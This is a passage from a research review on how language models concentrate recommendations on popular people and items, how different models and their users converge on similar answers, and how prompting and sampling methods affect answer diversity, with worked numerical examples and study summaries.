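Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) were more critical in *Whose Name Comes Up?*. The open models they audited favoured senior and highly cited scientists, included too few Asian scientists and too many White ones, and reproduced the existing majority of men. Differences in the two studies' fields, models and reference data could explain their different results on race. Their results on gender hardly differ. Tian and colleagues found that the models' gender balance was almost identical to reality and concluded that there was no bias, whereas Barolo and colleagues count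 reproducing the same kind of imbalance as a bias.

The evidence on citations depends just as much on what the recommendations are compared with. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues found that models asked to generate reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers, recent papers and prestigious journals. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on expert lists. But citation counts had helped determine which papers made those lists, so even very famous papers could have fewer citations than the lists' average. Tian and colleagues also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as an error, which removed most little-known papers before the comparison. Their result is therefore compatible with a strong preference for famous papers.

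The prompt can also change whom a model recommends. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, note that most audits don't show whether a failure comes from the model or its setup. The third *Whose Name Comes Up?* study (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) varied the language, location and role in the prompt across 43 models and six disciplines. Prompts set in Japan produced accurate but very similar lists that favoured highly productive scholars, while prompts set in South Africa produced less accurate lists. An audit that used only one generic prompt would have missed both problems.

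### Three tests that can disagree

The disagreement over gender is about what counts as a fair result, so more data can't settle it. To test for fairness, auditors commonly compare a group's share of mentions with its share of the qualified pool, check whether mentions go to the best candidates, or check whether equally good candidates from different groups are mentioned equally often.

Suppose a city has 100 qualified lawyers, 80 men and 20 women. A blind assessment rates 20 of the men and 10 of the women as excellent. Three models each recommend a lawyer 1,200 times.

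| Model | Who gets mentioned | Women's share | Matches the pool? | Names only excellent lawyers? | Treats equally good lawyers alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | All 100 lawyers, 12 times each | 20% | Yes | No | Yes |
| F | Excellent men 48 times each, excellent women 24 times each | 20% | Yes | Yes | No |
| G | All 30 excellent lawyers, 40 times each | 33% | No | Yes | Yes |

Each model fails a different test, and no model could pass all three. Women are a third of the excellent lawyers, so a model that names only excellent lawyers and treats them alike has to give women a third of its mentions, not the fifth that the remaining test requires. A model can pass all three tests only when excellence is equally common among women and men.

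An auditor therefore has to choose which comparison to use. The pool test needs only a list of qualified candidates, so it is useful when no trustworthy measure of merit exists. However, like a comparison with citation shares, it does not correct for any unfairness that shaped the pool, such as past discrimination against women in physics. Barolo and colleagues' criticism makes sense on those grounds, and so does Tian and colleagues' view that such a model adds no bias of its own.

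A merit test suits requests where quality matters most, but it inherits any flaws in the measure of merit. Lichtenberg and colleagues use a version of this test for films, defining merit as relevance to the user. They accept that popular films may get more recommendations if those films suit users better. The equal-treatment test is the most direct way to detect discrimination. An auditor can run it by changing only the name on an otherwise identical profile.

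### Little-known candidates and social groups

All three tests can miss popularity bias. Suppose a model H recommends only three of the 30 excellent lawyers, two men and one woman, 400 times each. Women again get a third of the mentions, and excellent men and excellent women each average 40, as with model G. Comparing group averages therefore cannot distinguish the two models, even though H never recommends the other 27 excellent lawyers. A concentration measure shows the difference, because the effective number of answers is 30 for G and 3 for H.

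Conversely, a model could recommend hundreds of obscure lawyers equally often, all of them men. Audits should therefore report concentration and popularity separately from results for social groups.

An audit of medical recommendations, *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), shows that the two can differ in practice. The researchers varied the doctors' details at random so they could estimate each detail's effect separately. Patient ratings accounted for 38% of the total influence on the models' choices and fees for 24%. Names that suggested a woman or a Hispanic, South Asian or Black doctor raised the chance of a recommendation by one to three percentage points compared with names that suggested a White man.

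This fails a strict test of equal treatment, because the researchers had decided in advance to count only differences within 1.5 points as equal. But the difference runs in the opposite direction from the discrimination usually found among people. The researchers suspect that training meant to make models fairer has overcorrected. Being listed first was worth $11 per visit, similar to the name effects of $7 to $14. The models never mentioned either in their stated reasons. A step up in rating was worth much more, at $157 per visit. This emphasis on ratings could disadvantage a new doctor of any background who has had little time to build a reputation.

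### Whether fame stands in for quality

Patients have good reason to care about ratings, and the same defence applies to famous films or papers when fame is a sign of quality. Even then, Daniil and colleagues note that users are more likely to already know a very popular item, which makes recommending it less useful.

To test the defence, an auditor can change an item's prestige while leaving its content alone. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports this test on eight models. When the prestige information attached to the papers changed but their titles and abstracts stayed the same, 39% of the recommendations changed, mostly in favour of higher prestige. The most susceptible model was 2.8 times as susceptible as the least. Some recommendations might change even between identical runs, so the shift towards prestige is better evidence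 of bias than the 39% figure.

A model might still use prestige sensibly, as a clue to quality that an abstract doesn't show. Blind expert ratings of the full papers would help test this.

The reverse experiment is to hide prestige and see whether the concentration disappears. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gathered 120 real papers on one topic in machine learning. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the dates, and hid the journals and citation counts. For each of 120 writing tasks, they gave a model 30 of the papers, picked at random, and let it cite at most ten. Without this limit, the models cited most of the papers they were given and showed no clear favourites.

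Across eleven models, the 12 most-cited papers received between 23% and 30% of all citations, compared with the 15.6% they would have received by random choice. Between 2 and 20 papers got no citations, although each had appeared about 30 times. Citations can therefore remain concentrated on a few papers even when nothing in the prompt shows which papers are famous.

Hiding the citation counts does not completely hide fame, because the models may have recognised some papers from their titles. To reduce this problem, the researchers left out very famous papers and limited the collection to those with 50 to 500 citations. In tests that included reworded records, content explained about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, which makes it less likely that the model was reacting to familiar wording. It might still recognise a reworded paper, however.

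If the favoured papers were clearly better, experts should have favoured them too. Eight experts completed 53 of the same tasks, and the 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% by chance. The models' figures on those tasks were 24.5% to 31.9%. Asking the models for only a list of citations, as the experts had provided, did not remove the gap. This counts against the idea that the models were simply recognising quality. But the evidence about experts in general is weak, because one person did 41 of the tasks, and experts may disagree about quality even when there are real differences.

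### When recommendations feed the next model

A recommendation can bring an item more customers, and a later model may then learn from those customers' choices. Suppose two hotels are equally good, and 60% of last year's guests chose hotel A. If a model learns from these bookings and exaggerates the lead as much as a temperature of 0.5 would, it recommends A 69% of the time. If every guest follows the model and each new model learns from the latest bookings in the same way, A's share grows to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

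Now suppose that only half of the guests follow the model and the rest divide evenly between the hotels. A's share falls from 60% to 59.6% in the first round and keeps falling slowly. The model is just as biased as before, but the loop no longer makes A's lead grow, so the outcome depends on how many people follow the advice as well as on the model.

Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated such a loop in *EchoTrace*, using records of films, books and local businesses. They divided the later part of each record into five periods. In each period, a recommender suggested as many items to each active user as that user had actually consumed. The simulation then recorded the suggestions as if the user had chosen them, and the recommender trained on the enlarged data before the next period.

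Researchers tested three ways of using a language model. In two of them, GPT-4o either invented extra user choices or wrote profiles of users and items, and a conventional system learned from the result. In all three datasets, both methods recommended items that were more popular than the ones people actually chose. In the third, an older open model, OPT-6.7B, made the recommendations directly, and the popularity gap stayed about the same or shrank slightly. Between 4% and 13% of its recommendations were for items that did not exist, which may have made its recommendations look less popular overall.

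Overall, the popularity gap continued to grow between the first period and the fifth. Part of that growth could be automatic. An item's popularity was its number of recorded choices, and the simulation adds a choice each time it recommends the item. If popularity scores were updated every period, repeatedly recommended items would become more popular by definition. Using the scores from before the simulation would avoid this.

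Park and colleagues describe their main setting, in which users accept every suggestion, as a stress test rather than a realistic deployment. Researchers can use a simulation like this to show that a loop can widen a gap under stated assumptions, and to compare systems under those assumptions. They cannot use it to measure how much exposure real items gain or lose, because real users ignore many suggestions and find things in other ways. Park and colleagues also ran a version in which half of the choices came from real behaviour. This is a useful check because the hotel example shows how much that proportion can matter.

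Repeated use creates a loop of this kind only if recommendations change what people or models see next. Alemohammad and colleagues ran their citation task for twelve rounds with eight models, adding the papers the models wrote to the collection each round. The papers shown in each task were still chosen at random, so being cited did not make a paper more likely to appear later. The models' preferences grew neither weaker nor stronger, although they applied to fewer of the original papers as those became rarer.

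Measuring this feedback loop in real use would require records of which suggestions people followed. A trial could randomly assign some users to a model whose training data excludes choices prompted by earlier recommendations. If recommendations became more concentrated over time for the other users but not for this group, the loop would be the likely cause.

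## Measuring whether models and their users become alike

Recommendations can shape the data that later models learn from, and this feedback loop can narrow the range of answers over time. The range can also narrow without the loop, if models from different companies already give similar answers or if people adopt what a model suggests. Researchers often call all of this homogenisation, but three things need to be measured separately: how often one model repeats itself, how often different models give the same answer, and how much more alike people's work becomes when they use a model.

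### Repetition, agreement and convergence

For short answers, an evaluator can make the first two measurements by counting matches. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the shares of answer $i$ in the replies of two models. Two replies from the first model match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is its Simpson concentration. One reply from each model match with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. Dividing this by the average of the two models' own match rates gives their overlap, which ecologists call the Morisita–Horn index:

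$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2}$$

The overlap is 0 when the models share no answers and 1 when they give every answer equally often.

| First model | Second model | Two replies from one model match | One reply from each match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always *oak* | Always *maple* | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always *oak* | Always *oak* | 100% | 100% | 1 |
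| 50 trees, evenly | The same 50, evenly | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| 25 trees, evenly | 25 other trees, evenly | 4% | 0% | 0 |

The first row shows why repetition does not imply agreement. Claude Fable 5 comes close to this case, since it always answered *gouda* while the usual cheese in the census was *cheddar*. In the third row, the models rarely match but are interchangeable, so a user gains nothing by switching between them. Inferring repetition from agreement is safer, because two models cannot match each other more often than they match themselves on average. If they agree most of the time, at least one of them must be repetitive.

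Whether people's work converges also depends on how they use the answers and what they would have written anyway. About 31% of students named *oak* first without help. If half of all the students took their answer from models that give *oak* 95% of the time, its share would rise to 63%, and the chance that two students both named it would rise from about 10% to 40%. If they used the model only to check their spelling, their choice of tree would not change. If each student took their answer from a different model, and each model had its own fixed answer, the students' answers could become more varied.

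### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models both repeat themselves and agree with one another comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gathered 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with GPT-4, using GPT-4o to pick out those with many valid answers. For the main tests, they sent 100 of these queries to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of them. They compared responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

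In 79% of cases, the 50 responses that one model gave to one query had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 and was highest between DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases.

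In their most striking example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 responses from 25 models to the query "Write a metaphor about time". The responses formed two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also examined reward models, which score answers during training, as a possible cause. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from reward models and other automated judges. The scores correlated less with human ratings among responses that people considered about equally good. The researchers suggest that training could favour one of several equally good answers. However, a narrower range of ratings lowers a correlation even if the judges are no worse, so the drop alone is weak evidence that reward models cause the agreement.

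### One dominant image and a fairer baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that there are two clusters. The plot reduces each embedding from many dimensions to two. In their replication with newer models and twelve topics, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Three types of clustering program, applied to far more of each embedding, never found two clusters. They found between 4 and 52 per topic, and their counts differed too much for any particular one to mean much.

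Reading the metaphors is more informative. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses. The next most common images were a sculptor at 18.4%, a pickpocket at 16.4% and a weaver at 13.6%, with some responses offering several images. Another 23 images appeared in fewer than seven responses each. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. In those responses, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%.

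The models therefore produce one dominant image and many rare ones, so the concentration is real but there is no second cluster. Time also shows more concentration than most of the twelve topics, since its answers were among the least varied. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe two "visually prominent regions" of the plot, which is easier to defend.

The second dispute is about the baseline. Any two sensible replies to the same query share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so they look far more alike than replies to unrelated queries. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They used a clustering program to identify different ideas for 50 queries and labels from a language model for 15.

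| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same query, same model, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 61% |

A score above 0.8 therefore does not by itself show that two responses make the same point. But the share of same-model responses above 0.8 is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share for pairs with different ideas, so some similarity remains unexplained. That ratio is approximate because Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, while their charts appear to count queries by average similarity. The 61% also comes from a test with min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety, and the ordinary method gave at least as much similarity.

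The remaining effect is also evidence of repetition rather than agreement, because the 61% compares each model only with itself. Between different models, average similarity ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about the same as for replies with different ideas. Embeddings therefore give stronger evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with one another.

Jiang and colleagues also measured agreement by taking the 50 most similar responses to each query and counting how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had its own distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the 25 models were interchangeable. The models therefore fall between these extremes, but we can't tell whether eight is high without knowing the count for 25 independent writers.

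### Models compared with people

People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a model that does it constantly could be copying them. Neither study of the metaphors included human responses. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wenger and Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, answers from the same company's models were even more alike. The experiment is better evidence of agreement because it compares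 models with one another and people with one another.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) provides a human baseline for metaphors. The researchers asked 644 people to describe four bad experiences, such as a boring class or a messy room, and ended the session of anyone who repeatedly switched browser tabs. They then asked three models to write as each of those people, using details such as the person's age, education and native language.

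They measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others written for the same task. People working without AI scored about 0.4, while the simulated groups scored roughly 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.57 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Each simulated group came from one model, so the gap shows that a single model's metaphors are more alike than those of different people, even when the model plays hundreds of different people. These scores don't measure how similar the three models' metaphors were to one another.

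### Second choices and differences between models

The census needs no similarity threshold, because two one-word answers either match or don't. High modal shares show that most models give the same first choice in many categories. Parikh also checked the answers that differed from the most common one. *Mustard* accounts for 91% of condiment answers other than *ketchup*, *Tesla* for 95% of inventors other than *Edison*, and *broccoli* for 83% of vegetables other than *carrot*.

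These percentages pool eight answers from each model, so they mix repetition within a model with agreement between models. *Carrot* made up 92% of the 828 vegetable answers. About 55 of the remaining 66 or so were *broccoli*, which could have come from just seven models that said it every time. The evidence of agreement is stronger for fruit, where *mango* made up 77% of the answers other than *apple*, or roughly 108 answers, which must have come from at least 14 models. Counting each model once would separate the two effects.

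A shared second choice suggests that the models agree on more of the ranking than its top item. Models vary greatly in how far down that ranking they go. Parikh took each model's distinct answers, excluding the panel's favourite, and calculated the proportion that were the panel's second or third choice. It was 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18% for Phi-4.

The average surprisal scores vary widely too, from 1.00 to 5.30 bits. Without Phi-4, the highest is 3.68, and the rest of the panel still gives the most conventional model's answers about six times as often as the least conventional model's. Models tuned to play characters or adapted by hobbyists average 2.50 bits, and small open models average 2.33. Models from the major American labs average 1.54 and those from the Chinese labs 1.59, so choosing between American and Chinese models seems to make little difference to how conventional the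 answers are.

Models from the same family resemble each other more closely than other models do. Parikh first looked for individual pairs that shared rare answers unusually often, and found none after allowing for how much each model avoids the usual answers and how far down the ranking it goes. A simpler test had flagged 259 of the 5,460 possible pairs, but two models that both avoid the usual answers will share rare ones more often anyway. Because a single pair shares too few rare answers in 96 categories for the test to detect much, Parikh also combined the pairs by family. The closest match was from the same family for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendencies.

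Newer models are not uniformly more conventional. The table shows how surprisal changed within six families.

| Family | Average surprisal in bits, in order of release |
|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5), 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro), 1.13 (3.6 Flash) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20), 1.20 (4.7) |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5 72B), 1.20 (3.8 2.4T) |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku), 1.00 (Opus 4.5), 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |
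| DeepSeek | 1.61 (v3-0324), 3.23 (v3.2), 1.81 (v4 Pro) |

Across 58 models in these families, later releases tended to have lower surprisal (a correlation of −0.27). But this comparison mixes large and small models. When Parikh compared releases only within the same size tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance. Four families became more conventional, and DeepSeek showed no steady trend. Claude also became more conventional until its fifth generation, when some models became less so.

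The panel contains many recent models, which could make recent answers look conventional by definition. Parikh therefore rescored the models against panels with equal numbers of models from three periods, and the ranking hardly changed.

### Experiments with users

Agreement between models affects culture only if people take up the models' ideas. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes two early studies that found they do. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with AI were rated more creative but were more alike. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas were also more alike when people brainstormed with ChatGPT.

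de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 such studies. The conference version of their analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random piece of work made with AI would score higher than a random piece made without it about 59% of the time. That is a small effect for any one piece, but it could add up when millions of people use the same few models. The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem than when almost any idea would do.

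Dong and Yakura's experiment shows that the effect depends on what the model contributes. They assigned native and non-native English speakers to three groups. The first worked alone, the second saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing, and the third wrote their own metaphors and then saw five suggested explanations. The table gives the average similarity of the metaphors, excluding their explanations.

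| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Suggested metaphors made both groups' work more alike, while suggested explanations had no clear effect on the metaphors. Non-native speakers' work was more varied at first, but the researchers could no longer detect this difference once the model supplied ideas. When they included the explanations in the comparison, the work of the group that saw suggested explanations also became more alike. The model therefore seems to have made the part of the text it helped to write less varied. Even the group that saw suggested metaphors stayed much closer to unaided people than to the simulated writers.

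The convergence does little harm to an individual writer. Raters who did not know which texts involved AI scored native speakers' metaphors 4.8 points higher out of 100 for novelty and surprise when the model had suggested ideas. Each writer therefore has a reason to accept suggestions that make the whole collection less varied.

One experiment found no sign of convergence. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned 210 students to study a topic and write an essay with or without access to AI. The essays written with access were slightly less alike than those written without it, though the difference could be due to chance. But only 69% of the students with access used it, mostly to explain difficult concepts, and 16% used it to draft text. The result fits Dong and Yakura's finding that convergence depends on how much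 of the content comes from the model.

The variety of the suggestions may also matter. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), people wrote stories after seeing plot ideas from a range of AI personas, and their stories did not become more alike. The researchers describe the study as underpowered, so it could have missed a modest effect.

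Johnson, Duckworth and Green compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but had less varied ideas, both within essays and between them. Someone measuring only vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that the essays had become more diverse. Other things changed in those years too. For example, a 2023 Supreme Court ruling on the use of race in American admissions may have affected what applicants chose to write about. However, three controlled experiments support the view that AI use was at least part of the cause.

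### Whether the convergence lasts

If people write alike only while they use a model, their writing should become varied again when they stop. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 students over a week. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and seventh days. On the five days between, 31 students used ChatGPT and 30 did not. A month later, both groups listed uses for a sponge in a follow-up survey.

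The students with ChatGPT produced more creative work while they had it. This advantage disappeared when they lost it, but their ideas remained more alike than the other students' ideas. The two groups' similarity scores had started out about equal, at 0.35 and 0.36. After a month, the former ChatGPT users' ideas scored 0.39 and the others' 0.33.

This is only suggestive evidence that convergence can last. The month-later result comes from one task, and it is hard to be sure in a survey that nobody used ChatGPT. The statistical test may also overstate the certainty. A group of 31 people forms 465 pairs, but one person with a very ordinary list affects 30 of them, so the pairs are not independent. A better test would randomly reassign people, rather than pairs, to the two groups and measure how often a gap of 0.06 arises by chance.

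*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2024) also found in randomised experiments that people's ideas can remain more alike after they stop using strategies a model gave them. De Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis suggests the same, but Dolan reports that this part of the analysis rests on few studies and is tentative.

A larger experiment could test whether the convergence lasts after people stop using AI, and whether agreement between models affects how alike their users' work becomes. One group would work without AI, a second would use a single model, and each person in a third would be assigned one of several models from different companies. If the third group's work became as uniform as the second's, spreading users across companies would not protect variety. If it stayed about as varied as the first group's, the convergence would come mainly from many people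 using the same model. All three groups would do a new task without AI after a week and again after a month.

### When every system passes over the same person

Agreement between models can also harm the people they assess. A rejected job applicant can usually try another employer, but this is little help if every employer's system makes the same mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked whether shared algorithms lead to this pattern, which they called outcome homogenisation.

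Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants each apply to four employers, and each employer's system rejects 200 of them. If the systems decide independently, the chance of four rejections is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so only one or two people are rejected by all four. If the systems all reject the same people, 200 applicants are. An audit of any one employer would find the same 20% rejection rate in both cases.

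One way to measure this is to divide the observed rate of rejection by every system by the rate expected if the systems were independent:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{rejected by all})}{\prod_k P(\text{rejected by system } k)}$$

$H$ is 1 for independent systems and 125 when these four reject the same people.

The ratio is less useful for recommendations, because each system passes over most candidates anyway. Suppose four assistants each recommend 100 of 1,000 equally good photographers. If they choose independently, about 344 photographers appear on at least one list. If they all choose the same people, only 100 do. The number left off every list rises from about 656 to 900, so the ratio is only 1.4 even though 244 more photographers get no recommendation. Auditors should therefore report how many candidates at least one system recommended.

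A high ratio doesn't prove that the systems share a mistake either. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 job applicants are unqualified and every system correctly rejects them, and that each system also rejects 100 of the other 900 at random. Each system still rejects 200 people, and the ratio is about 63 because about 100 people are still rejected by every system, almost none of whom are qualified. To find out whether good candidates are being rejected everywhere, the auditor has to calculate the ratio among candidates of similar quality, using a measure of quality that doesn't come from the systems themselves.

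## Getting a wider range of answers and checking the cost

A candidate whom every system leaves out can benefit only if at least one system changes its answers. Methods for changing them range from rewording the request, which takes almost no effort, to retraining the model, which requires access to its weights. All of these methods can lower the quality of the answers or introduce items that don't exist, so an evaluator should measure these problems along with the gain in variety.

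### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for a list. A list might satisfy users who want different things, which no single answer can do.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of request on their 40 questions with many valid answers. For each kind, they collected 100 answers per question, in lists of 20 when they requested a list. The table shows averages for eight models.

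| Request | Valid answers covered | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, in separate conversations | 10% | 100% |
| Another answer, again and again in one conversation | 51% | 96% |
| Plain lists | 64% | 96% |
| Lists with a probability for each answer | 67% | 96% |
| The same, with further lists in one conversation | 71% | 96% |

Plain lists covered more than six times as many valid answers as separate requests, but about 4% of their answers were wrong, compared with almost none from separate requests.

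Asking for another answer in the same conversation worked less well. With Claude Sonnet 4, it covered 20% of the valid answers, compared with 60% for lists. A stricter request would rule out earlier answers by name, but the model may then mostly give its next most common answer. *Mustard* was the usual runner-up to *ketchup* in the census, so asking for a condiment other than ketchup would probably produce a lot of mustard. Exclusions also last for only one conversation, so the next user still gets *ketchup* first unless the software keeps a shared record of its suggestions.

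Liu and colleagues found that answers became worse and more uneven further down a list, and that answers requested one at a time were better on average. Lists still scored higher on a measure that adds up the quality of all the distinct answers. The best single model reached 23.8% of the possible total with lists and 18.5% with separate requests. Asking for a list makes little difference if *oak* always comes first and people take the first item. Software that needs only one answer can avoid this by picking an item from the list at random.

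### Asking for something unusual

When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain question. But *durian* made up 44% of the answers and *rambutan* 34%, so the answers were only about as varied as an even split among three fruits (measured by Simpson concentration). The models had moved from the best-known fruit to the best-known unusual fruit. Asking for a "hidden gem" among a city's hotels could likewise send every visitor to the same one.

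Schaeffer and colleagues showed that more elaborate wording can help make models less alike. Jiang and colleagues had concluded that the solution had to come from training, because most of the similarity remained when they tried a sampling method called min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence of whether other remedies that leave the model unchanged would work, and that Jiang and colleagues never showed that a change in training would work.

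To test a simple alternative, the researchers wrote five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic before collecting any data. They tried them on 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 replies for each combination. One rewording just added the word "creative", and another told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. A third told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

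Each rewording produced more varied replies than the plain request in 80% to 92% of embedding-based comparisons. The effect on ideas was smaller. A labelling model looked for one core idea in each reply. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies the model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The model also failed to classify 39–45% of these replies, compared with 20% for the plain request, so these figures are uncertain.

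The experiment shows that rewording a prompt can raise variety without retraining. This doesn't contradict the claim that a good solution should work without effort from users, although a developer could put such wording in the system prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues did not resolve how the rewordings affected the quality of the metaphors.

### Verbalized Sampling

In Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues' own method, the model writes several answers and gives a probability for each. They use a system prompt to instruct the model to give five possible responses to every query, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. In a variant, they instruct it to sample from the tails instead, with each response's probability below a stated limit such as 0.10.

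The idea is that a model whose training has narrowed its answers still gives the most likely reply to any prompt. Asked to "Tell me a joke about coffee", it gives the single most likely joke, but asked for a distribution of jokes, it should give a set that resembles the range in the pretraining text. This is plausible, but the direct evidence that the probabilities the model gives match that text comes from one question, about US states.

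For poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary requests, measured with embeddings. It also recovered some of the variety that preference tuning seemed to have removed. Poems from a tuned 70-billion-parameter Tülu model had 24% of the base model's diversity with ordinary requests and 67% with Verbalized Sampling.

Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers rather than from the probabilities. People rated how different the two outputs in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

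| Task | Ordinary request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieves nearly all of the improvement. The same is true of the 40 questions, where the basic method raised coverage by 57 points and plain lists account for 54 of them. The probabilities make more difference for poems and stories.

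They can also help when the software has to choose a single reply. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person persuades another to give to charity, and the software picked one of the model's candidate replies at each turn. The gap between the simulated and real distributions of donations fell from 0.39 with ordinary requests to 0.29 with plain lists, and to 0.20 or 0.25 with Verbalized Sampling, depending on how the software picked. (The measure is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions.)

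Some models wrote more varied but lower-quality poems with Verbalized Sampling. A Claude model scored GPT-4.1's poems at 68.6 with ordinary requests and 63.7 with Verbalized Sampling. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 48.7 to 41.5, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed. Asking for further batches in the same conversation avoided the loss for GPT-4.1, which scored 69.6. Requesting more candidates at a time generally increased diversity and lowered quality.

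Zhang and colleagues also checked accuracy and safety. On 300 factual questions, the top answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 31% for ordinary requests. On 353 harmful requests, six models refused 97.5% on average, compared with 98.2% for ordinary requests, or about three fewer refusals per model. Plain lists reduced refusals slightly more.

The accuracy check is reassuring about the most likely answer, but a user who wants variety also gets unlikely ones. The 4% error rate on the 40 questions is therefore more relevant to that user, and it may be higher for subjects that models know less well than US states. There is also a limit to how unlikely an answer a prompt can elicit. On these questions, models often returned nothing when the prompt required answers with probabilities well below 1%.

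### Why temperature and min-p change so little

Raising the temperature costs nothing extra where a service allows it, but many services ignore the setting. It achieves little when one answer has nearly all the probability. For example, a model might give *oak* a probability of 99.89%, *maple* 0.07% and *willow* 0.03%, with the remaining 0.01% spread evenly over 100,000 stray tokens, such as fragments of words.

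| Temperature | *Oak* | *Maple* and *willow* together | Stray tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.89% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 1.1% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 23.8% | 1.0% | 75.2% |

*Oak* no longer dominates at a temperature of 2, but almost all of the probability it loses goes to the stray tokens because there are so many of them. The two good alternatives never get much more than 1%.

Min-p sampling removes the stray tokens by dropping every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.01, applied after a temperature of 2, *oak* gets 95.8% and the other two trees share 4.2%. With a fraction of 0.1, *maple* and *willow* disappear and the model always answers *oak*. Min-p can make a high temperature safer, but by itself it only removes possible answers. Schaeffer and colleagues report that human ratings collected by min-p's developers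 show no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling. Min-p's failure to reduce similarity in Jiang and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence about other remedies.

Experiments show that temperature has less effect once a model's range of likely outputs has narrowed. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) explains that assistants respond little to sampling settings because they have fewer plausible next words. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) compared how the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B chose moves in games. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 increased the base model's entropy by 1.21, but the fine-tuned model's by only about 0.15.

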